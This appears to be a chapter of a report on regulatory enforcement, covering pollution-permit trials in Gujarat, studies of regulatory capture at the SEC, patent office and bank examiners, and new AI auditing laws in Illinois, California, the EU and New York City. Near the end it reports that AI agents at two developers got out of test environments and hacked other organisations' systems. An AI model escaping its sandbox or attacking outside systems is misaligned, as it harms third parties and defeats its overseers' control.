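Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, tested the effect of attaching consequences to pollution readings. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) made 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat install monitors that measured particulates continuously. A lottery put 162 plants into a new market and left 156 under the old rules. Plants in the market needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted. The GPCB capped total emissions, gave away 80 percent of the permits and sold the rest.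 Plants could then trade them.

At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant without enough permits lost 200 rupees from its prepaid deposit for every kilogram of emissions its permits didn't cover. Offers to buy or sell permits averaged about 11 rupees per kilogram. Breaking the rule therefore cost about 18 times as much as obeying it, and the monitors made detection nearly certain. Becker's condition would have held even if the monitors had detected only one violation in ten. In the first period, two plants fell short. The GPCB fined both and closed one for two weeks because that plant had also not paid its deposit.

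Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than plants outside it, though the size of the estimate depends on how the researchers filled in missing readings. Plants in the market also had enough permits 99 percent of the time, whereas before the trial only about two-thirds had met the old limits on the concentration of particulates in their smoke. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two rules limit different things.

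Part of the reduction came from the GPCB's strict limit, which it lowered from 280 to 170 tonnes a month after getting better data and seeing how cheap permits were. The trial therefore shows that the regulator could enforce a tighter limit, but it does not show that any such market would cut pollution by a quarter. Trading also lowered the cost of the reduction by an estimated 11 percent, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply cut more and sold their spare permits. Nearly all the plants already owned filters or similar equipment, which the government had been able to make them buy under the old rules but had not been able to make them use properly.

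The market's rules also covered missing data, which American regulators often tolerate in their own air monitors. If a plant's monitor stopped reporting, the GPCB assumed that the plant was polluting heavily. The more data was missing, the more pollution it assumed, so a plant gained nothing by switching its monitor off.

The researchers helped design the market and sat on the committee that oversaw it, so they had a stake in its success. Random assignment and automatic readings leave less room for that stake to affect the results than a survey or expert judgements would. The GPCB was convinced, and it brought the remaining plants into the market in 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad in 2023.

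### Why the inspection trials disagree

Random inspections reduced injuries in California, but extra inspections hardly improved compliance in Gujarat. One likely reason is that employers bear some of the cost of injuries. The Institute for Work & Health found moderate evidence that injuries fall when a firm's insurance premiums depend on its past claims. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine may therefore save the employer money, so the employer has a reason to fix it even without a fine. But a factory that treats its waste water pays for a benefit that goes to people downstream. An inspector can change the factory's behaviour only by making pollution expensive, and visits did not make it expensive for most factories in Gujarat.

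Penalties may matter too. American safety inspectors can fine an employer for a single ordinary hazard, whereas the GPCB kept its costly penalties for extreme polluters. Another difference is that the GPCB already targeted many visits at the worst factories before it added random ones, while California's lottery could send inspectors to workplaces where no complaint or accident had brought them.

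The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. If the federal lottery gives a better estimate than the Californian one, the benefit of a random safety inspection is about 4 percent. A trial with a few hundred factories could easily miss an effect of that size on pollution.

### Do the results apply elsewhere?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings on auditors may not hold in other industries or countries. The reform worked in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the factories. Where an agency ignores even extreme violations, more honest audits would improve its information but change little else.

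Pollution is also easy to check. A second laboratory can repeat a reading at the same outlet ten days later, and if both laboratories are honest, the results should usually be close. A financial auditor must judge, for example, whether customers will pay their debts, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying auditors to match a second opinion could teach them to report what most others would say, even though the most valuable finding might be one that nobody else had noticed.

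Random assignment suits work that any qualified person can start at once. An accountant may need months to understand a large bank, so the researchers suggest assigning auditors to such complex work for longer than a year. Random assignment can also improve audits less where auditors already do their jobs reasonably well. In Gujarat, factories were buying audits for less than the cost of doing them, so there was a lot to improve.

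The central finding, that auditors' incentives affect what they report, probably applies more widely. It fits the American evidence that credit rating agencies are more lenient with clients who pay them, and that auditors do better work once the PCAOB inspects them. In the trial, the reports became more accurate and the factories also polluted less, which shows that changing these incentives can reduce the harm itself.

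It is less clear how much freedom officials should have. In Gujarat, inspectors who used their own judgement did better than a lottery. Kang and Silveira estimate that if California's water regulators could not adapt penalties to the polluter, enforcement would cost more and the most harmful polluters would comply less. But the Surat market succeeded with fines that left officials almost no choice. These results are compatible because judgement is valuable when an agency can visit only a few sites or when some firms find it much harder to comply than others. In Surat, the monitors covered every plant, and a plant that found it expensive to clean up could buy permits from one that did not, but most harms are harder to measure and trade than dust from a chimney.

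Like the natural experiments, these trials measured ordinary harm, not rare disasters. The Gujarat trials also needed a regulator willing to let outsiders test its work. The GPCB had collaborated with these researchers for about a decade and allowed them to publish evidence that its audits were largely fictional. An agency that did not want to know how much the factories it regulated polluted would have had little reason to agree.

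## Regulatory capture: theories and tests

When an agency is slow to find or punish violations, critics often say that the industry has captured it. Commentators on the left and right said this about financial regulators after the crisis of 2007–2009. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that these claims rarely came with solid evidence. "Capture" also covers several theories that differ on how an industry gets its way, and therefore on what an investigator should expect to find.

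### How an industry might capture its regulator

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. They start with energy and public support, lose both as attention moves elsewhere, and end up protecting the businesses they oversee. Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. He thought it wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it," because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it grew older.

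If Bernstein was right, enforcement should weaken as an agency ages. Federal workplace inspections did prevent fewer injuries in the 1990s than around 1980, but that may be because inspectors dealt with the easiest hazards first. The SEC fits the theory less well, because it began to expose a larger share of corporate frauds after the Enron scandal, when it was almost 70 years old.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit from the start, mainly to keep out competitors. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets members of a trade limit the number of newcomers. Engstrom (2013) gives the classic explanation of why an industry can get the rules it wants at the public's expense. Suppose that each year a rule costs ten companies $5 million each and saves 100 million consumers $1 each. The rule is worth twice what it costs,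 but each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist to oppose it, while no consumer has reason even to write a letter.

Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will welcome regulation. This prediction fits licensing better than pollution control, which companies often fight. Moss and Carpenter add that agencies devoted to a single industry have become far less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental rules. The EPA, for example, regulates many industries whose interests often conflict.

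Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, revised Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, politicians who want to stay in office favour an industry only until another favour would lose them more support from voters than it would gain them from the industry. No group gets everything it wants, and Peltzman expected the balance to shift toward producers in recessions and toward consumers in booms.

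Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained capture in 1991 as a problem of hidden information. Legislators often depend on an agency to tell them what a rule would cost a firm. Suppose an official learns that a firm could meet a strict standard cheaply, and the firm would save R dollars if the official kept quiet. The firm would pay up to R for silence. Handing over cash is illegal, so it uses indirect favours, such as a later job, and each dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm k dollars, where k is more than 1. The official does better by telling the truth only if the reward for doing so, w, is large enough:

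w > R ÷ k.

If silence is worth $4 million to the firm and a dollar of benefit costs it $2 to deliver, it can offer the official favours worth up to $2 million, which few agencies could match. The legislature can raise k by making favours harder to deliver, or lower R by writing rules that leave less to the official's discretion. The model predicts capture where a lot of money depends on facts that only the firm and the official know.

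Officials may also favour an industry without meaning to. In James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, they come to share its outlook because they identify with its people, respect their status or meet them often. This should make them lenient toward prestigious industries even when no job or money is on offer. The theory is hard to test, because an official who has absorbed an industry's assumptions behaves much like one who has weighed its arguments and been convinced. In Madoff's case, Kotz found no evidence that improper ties had affected the SEC's work, but this does not rule out that examiners deferred to a famous name.

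### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, a researcher must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the claim to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The researcher must also show that the industry sought this shift deliberately and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, because a motive or a benefit is not sufficient evidence of capture.

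Hardly any case meets this standard. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the closest case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the American market, but even there they find proof of the industry's own role hard to find. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture because they think seeing capture where there is none is the more common mistake.

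Stigler proposed a much easier test, which was to see who gained from a policy and infer that it was meant to benefit them. But almost any policy benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will almost always find some. For example, once large firms had complied with a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because the public supports it or because American laws are hard to change.

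Favourable treatment can arise even when the industry has no influence. Carpenter showed this in 2004 with a mathematical model of an agency that, like the FDA, approves products and learns about them from incoming evidence. Suppose a reviewer approves a drug once the probability that it is safe exceeds 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, and each month of good data doubles the odds. A company with a long safety record starts at 90 percent, or 9 to 1, and is approved after two months. A newcomer starts at 70 percent, or about 2.3 to 1, and needs four months. Someone who saw only the waiting times might conclude that the agency was protecting the established company.

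Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefits but leaves some. If lobbying weakens a pollution rule so that it prevents 700 deaths a year instead of 1,000, the lobbying causes 300 more deaths a year, but abolishing the rule would add another 700. They also distinguish capture that creates barriers to competition, which worried Stigler, from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. Corrosive capture is the kind that would widen the enforcement gap, the difference between the violations that occur and those that agencies find, penalise and correct.

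### Lawyers who leave the SEC

Regulators often go on to work for the industry they oversaw, or for law firms that represent it. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes former SEC employees who help companies counter investigations, soften penalties and win exemptions from the law. This revolving door could weaken enforcement if officials go easy on future employers. It could also strengthen enforcement, because law firms that defend clients against the SEC may want to hire lawyers who have shown skill in bringing such cases.

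To find out which effect is stronger, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 percent of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The researchers judged each lawyer's toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They did not count victories, because 93 percent of the cases settled.

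On most measures, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been about as tough as their colleagues. But those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher. When lawyers were ranked by how many such cases their later employer had handled, a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent more money collected, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

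Greater ability might explain both these lawyers' results and their job offers, although the pattern remained after deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and how likely each lawyer was to leave. They add that the SEC gets tough enforcement whichever explanation is right, but the distinction matters when deciding whether to close the revolving door. If the prospect of a good job makes lawyers work harder, banning moves to private jobs would weaken enforcement. If the most able lawyers are just more likely to leave, a ban might keep some of them at the SEC, though it might also discourage able lawyers from joining.

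The study also found a few signs of favours. On some measures, lawyers who later joined these specialist firms were less tough if they worked in Washington, where they had better access to senior officials, or if their future employer had many former SEC staff.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers could not see the cases the SEC chose not to bring. As a partial check, they looked at heavily publicised scandals, where the SEC had little choice but to act, so a lawyer could do a favour only by bringing a weak case. They found no extra leniency in those cases. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, accepted the findings but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that POGO had seen contacts between current and former staff long before investigations reached litigation.

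### Patent examiners and their future employers

Researchers can see both the applications that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office approve and those they refuse. A patent that is too generous keeps competitors from using ideas that should be free. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications to the examiners who judged them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each technical unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners cannot choose easy ones from a favourite firm.

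Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for how generous each examiner was overall and how often each firm's applications succeeded, so neither can explain that difference.

Examiners probably approved applications to get jobs, rather than joining firms because those firms' applications were good. They were also more generous to other potential employers, granting 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not. The patents granted to an examiner's future employer also seem to have been worse, since they received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure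 of quality.

This looks much more like doing favours than displaying skill. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because there is no evidence that the law firms set out to influence anyone. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an unspoken understanding is more likely than explicit deals. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that such understandings are harder to stop than bribery. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official can learn which conduct leads to a job by watching whom the industry hires. A standard of proof that requires intent by the industry will miss this kind of influence, even when it is very harmful.

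### Favours or a display of skill

The findings on SEC lawyers and patent examiners may both be right, because the jobs differ. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC sees how hard a government lawyer fights, and it can sell that skill to its clients. A firm that files patent applications has less reason to value an examiner who keeps refusing them. Examiners can also hide a favour more easily, since their supervisors approve most decisions without a close look, whereas SEC lawyers usually work in teams and their civil cases go before a court.

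The same lawyer can build a reputation by winning cases for the SEC and later use old contacts there to help clients avoid such cases. Evidence that lawyers enforce the rules aggressively before they leave the agency is therefore weak evidence that the revolving door does no harm afterwards.

Both studies concern people who handle individual cases. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and focus instead on the heads of the agency's divisions. They suggest that the revolving door among these officials may expose the agency to cultural bias, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. There are too few division heads for a statistical test like the one on lawyers, and they influence policy, which affects every case.

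### Companies with political connections

Companies can also influence an agency through politicians. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term connections, built through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. The link was stronger for contributions to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC and for payments to lobbyists who had worked there. According to the International Business Times, Correia studied companies that corrected their accounts between 1996 and 2006 and found that those contributing an extra $1 million over five years were half as likely to be prosecuted.

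It mattered which politicians and lobbyists companies paid, and a tendency for honest companies to be more politically active would not explain that. But companies choose how much to spend on politics, and those that spend a lot can probably also afford better lawyers, so political spending may not account for the whole difference.

Political spending does not keep the SEC away altogether. *Lobbying Against Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports that about half of SEC investigations involve companies that lobby, more than double the rate among companies in general. Some companies may start lobbying because they are in trouble, and large companies probably lobby more and are investigated more. The finding is compatible with Correia's result, because an investigation can end without charges.

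Politicians may protect a company that has never asked for help. *Government preferences and SEC enforcement* reports that large employers are less likely to face SEC enforcement, after adjusting for company size, accounting quality, political contributions and distance from an SEC office. In presidential election years, the same held for large employers headquartered in politically important states. A president who fears job losses in a closely contested state has a reason to want leniency there, regardless of the company's contributions. Investors lose as much from this leniency as from capture, but limits on lobbying would not prevent it.

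### Two examiners for the same bank

A study of American banks offers the most direct test of why some regulators are more lenient than others. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Both rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings almost certainly comes from the examiners.

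*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. Under federal examiners, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans. A bank was 40 percent more likely to become a problem bank later if its federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. The researchers checked that this was not just because examiners disagree more about complicated banks, but they did not claim that leniency caused the banks' problems.

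They then examined why some states were more lenient than others, and found that the best predictor was the local economy. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. Peltzman's theory predicts this tilt toward producers in bad times. The tilt does not require lobbying by banks, because state officials may fear that tough ratings will reduce local jobs and lending. State examiners were also closer to the federal standard where they had more experience or where the state spent more of its budget on training them.

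States where examiners often moved into finance were stricter, but they should have been the most lenient if examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. Measures of corruption in state government had no clear relation to leniency. An earlier version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), had concluded that capture explained some of the differences between states, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption or the revolving door as a cause.

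These tests could still have missed capture. The number of officials convicted of corruption in a state is a poor measure of how its bankers treat their examiners. Agarwal and colleagues interpret frequent moves into finance as a sign that a state has good examiners, but such moves also create opportunities for favours, and the two effects could partly cancel out. State examiners were especially lenient toward larger banks, which pay the state higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand. More new banks opened in the more lenient states, so a state that wants to attract banks has a reason to go easy on them. Banks would gain from this competition without corrupting anyone. The study also covers only fairly healthy banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so it leaves out the giants with the most political influence.

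### How much of the enforcement gap capture explains

No study has divided the enforcement gap among its causes, but simple arithmetic suggests that favours to connected firms explain little of it, because an agency cannot choose to overlook a violation it does not know about. Suppose a third of 1,000 frauds come to light and the SEC, without influence, would pursue half of those, or about 167. If one in five offenders has connections that halve its chance of facing a case, as in Correia's result, the SEC would bring 150 cases instead. Influence would then account for 17 of the 850 frauds that escaped enforcement, or 2 percent. It could account for much more of the harm, because connected companies are often large, and it would account for more of the frauds if it also discouraged the SEC from looking for them.

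The evidence for small budgets as a cause is stronger. Savings institutions took more risks after nearly all their supervisors resigned, and state bank examiners were more lenient when they had less training. Weak laws have also mattered. Gujarat's regulator could do little with readings from chimney monitors until new rules let it charge factories for the emissions recorded.

Political direction best explains sudden changes in enforcement. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) reports that SEC actions against public companies hit a record high in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and a record low in the second half, after a new administration took over. The career plans of the SEC's lawyers cannot have changed that much in a few months. The new leadership also dropped existing cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) cites the suit against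 the software company SolarWinds, which the SEC abandoned after two years, though a court had already dismissed most of the agency's claims.

Industry influence may also shape budgets, laws and political appointments. A company that persuades Congress to write a weak law does not need to win over the officials who enforce it. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture if the evidence met their standard, although they think deregulation is less likely to qualify when elected politicians approve it. Studies of lawyers and examiners cannot detect this kind of influence. They suggest that favours by individual officials explain a small part of the enforcement gap, and that short staffing and political priorities explain more. It is still unknown how much of the short staffing was caused by industry influence.

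## AI auditing bodies and their first results

Legislators are writing the first rules for auditing AI developers, and the industry has had a say in them from the start. Most of the rules concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Until recently, these companies largely tested their own models and decided what to publish. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on outside auditors, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models itself, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors voluntarily.

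AI auditing bodies have done hardly any audits. The first audit that a US law requires of a frontier developer is due in 2028. The evidence so far comes from an older New York City law on hiring software and from a few voluntary reviews of frontier developers.

| Scheme | Who audits and who pays | Access | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A private auditor that the developer hires and pays | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue over violations |
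| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (from 2028 and 2029) | Private auditors that the state approves or registers; the developer may pay | None guaranteed | No duty to publish findings | No set consequence for the developer |
| White House accord (auditors hired by December 31, 2026) | An external auditor that the company hires | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act (powers since August 2026) | The European Commission, with public money | Documents and the model itself | No duty to publish findings | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

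### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but not to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act covers only incidents in which the model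 gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

Once a year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties. The auditor has to explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan is good enough, so a developer that set a lax threshold for dangerous capabilities and kept to it could get a clean report.

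The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the Act does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer can make the auditor read this material on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The guarantee covers "materials" but doesn't mention interviews with staff.

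Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, which it may redact to protect trade secrets and security. The state receives the same redacted copy, and the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the Act, has no express right to the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy until five years after it retires the model, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

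A developer that breaks its own plan, skips the audit or makes misleading statements about its compliance risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours. By Becker's condition, a single $3 million fine could not deter a violation worth more than that to the company, even if the state were certain to detect it. A bad report does not itself lead to a penalty, but it may cost the company more than the fine if customers and investors read it.

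Developers helped shape these rules. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Because developers were not the only ones to raise concerns, the amendments are weak evidence of capture. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

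### Approved auditors in California and a study in Virginia

California has started by deciding who is qualified to audit AI. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom cited "recent incidents" as a reason and called for national regulation (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.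 An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

No company has to hire an IVO. One reason to hire one is that a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to disclose what it found at any company.

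AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. From January 2029, only people and firms on a public register may sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. The law also forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The final version does less to prevent the kind of implicit favour that the study of patent examiners found.

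Together, the two laws should produce vetted auditors but no demand for them, which would have to come from Illinois, from buyers and insurers, or from a later California law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's 2025 law on frontier AI as relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and on public bodies to check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

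Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have. The study must cover existing standards, other states' practices and the cost to the state, and the legislature set aside $25,000 for it. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which advocates AI regulation and advised legislators on audit bills, says it expects the commission to recommend licensing auditors and Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

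### A federal draft and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law that would go further than any state law. Under section 112, the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVOs would conduct audits twice a year and have some protection from lawsuits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

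The largest difference from Illinois is that an IVO under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, as well as check compliance. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

That judgement would be hard to defend. Suppose an auditor values a model's benefits at $50 billion and thinks it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another auditor puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the same model fails. Neither auditor could use a record of past disasters to show which figure was right. The narrower Illinois audit avoids this difficulty because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

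The draft would also replace some state laws on AI model development with federal rules. This could end the Illinois audits before they start, though Illinois law already lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if it includes independent audits that are at least as strict.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. The bill would also require independent audits and set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Neither version has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

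Meanwhile the Trump administration has relied on promises. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that had no deadlines. In early December they agreed to the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

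The accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company can meet the auditing commitment by signing a contract. The list of commitments doesn't specify what the auditor may see, what it should publish or what the company must do about a problem. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the dates. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience with a system in which a public agency oversees privately paid auditors, but the accord has no such agency.

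### The European Commission as inspector

In the European Union, a public authority, the European Commission, is responsible for checking general-purpose AI models. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a serious Europe-wide risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so.

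It can then order the developer to correct the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, about 100 times what Illinois could impose for a repeat violation.

In June the EU also appointed 60 independent experts. Under the Act, a scientific panel of this kind can alert the Commission to dangerous models. The inquiries into American agencies repeatedly found that people who understood a risk could not get the attention of those with the power to act. The panel could help with this problem, although an alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything.

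The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect the models companies sell but would have much less power over the tests where these incidents happened.

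### New York City's audits of hiring software

The longest record of compulsory AI audits comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

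The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For each group,

impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most successful group selected.

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination suit under other laws.

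Few employers have published the required disclosures. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have concluded that theirs falls outside the law, which covers only tools that heavily influence or replace a human decision. Employers largely make that judgment themselves. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

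The ratios in nearly all the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may well be fair, or employers may have fixed or dropped the worst ones before the audit, which would be a benefit. But employers with poor results have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 40 of the tools score below 0.8. If a third of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 of those with bad results do, the public will see 20 good audits and two bad ones. About 91 percent of the tools will then appear satisfactory, when only 60 percent are.

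The city made little effort to identify employers who were evading the law, although it could have done so. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with questions about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department. Even if calls were routed correctly, few people would complain, because rejected applicants seldom know how a tool scored them or anyone else.

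The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors did not establish that all 17 were violations, but even if only half were, the department had missed most of them. An auditing law can therefore fail, however good the audits are, if the regulator does not reliably check whether companies have had one.

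Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its revenue and computing thresholds make it harder for a developer to claim an exemption, and its law covers so few companies that a missing one would be obvious. From January 2027, each large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of filers.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews of frontier developers so far were not required by law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out two of them in 2026.

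In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up AI development. When a company's models improve faster, it has less time to find out whether each one is safe. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research.

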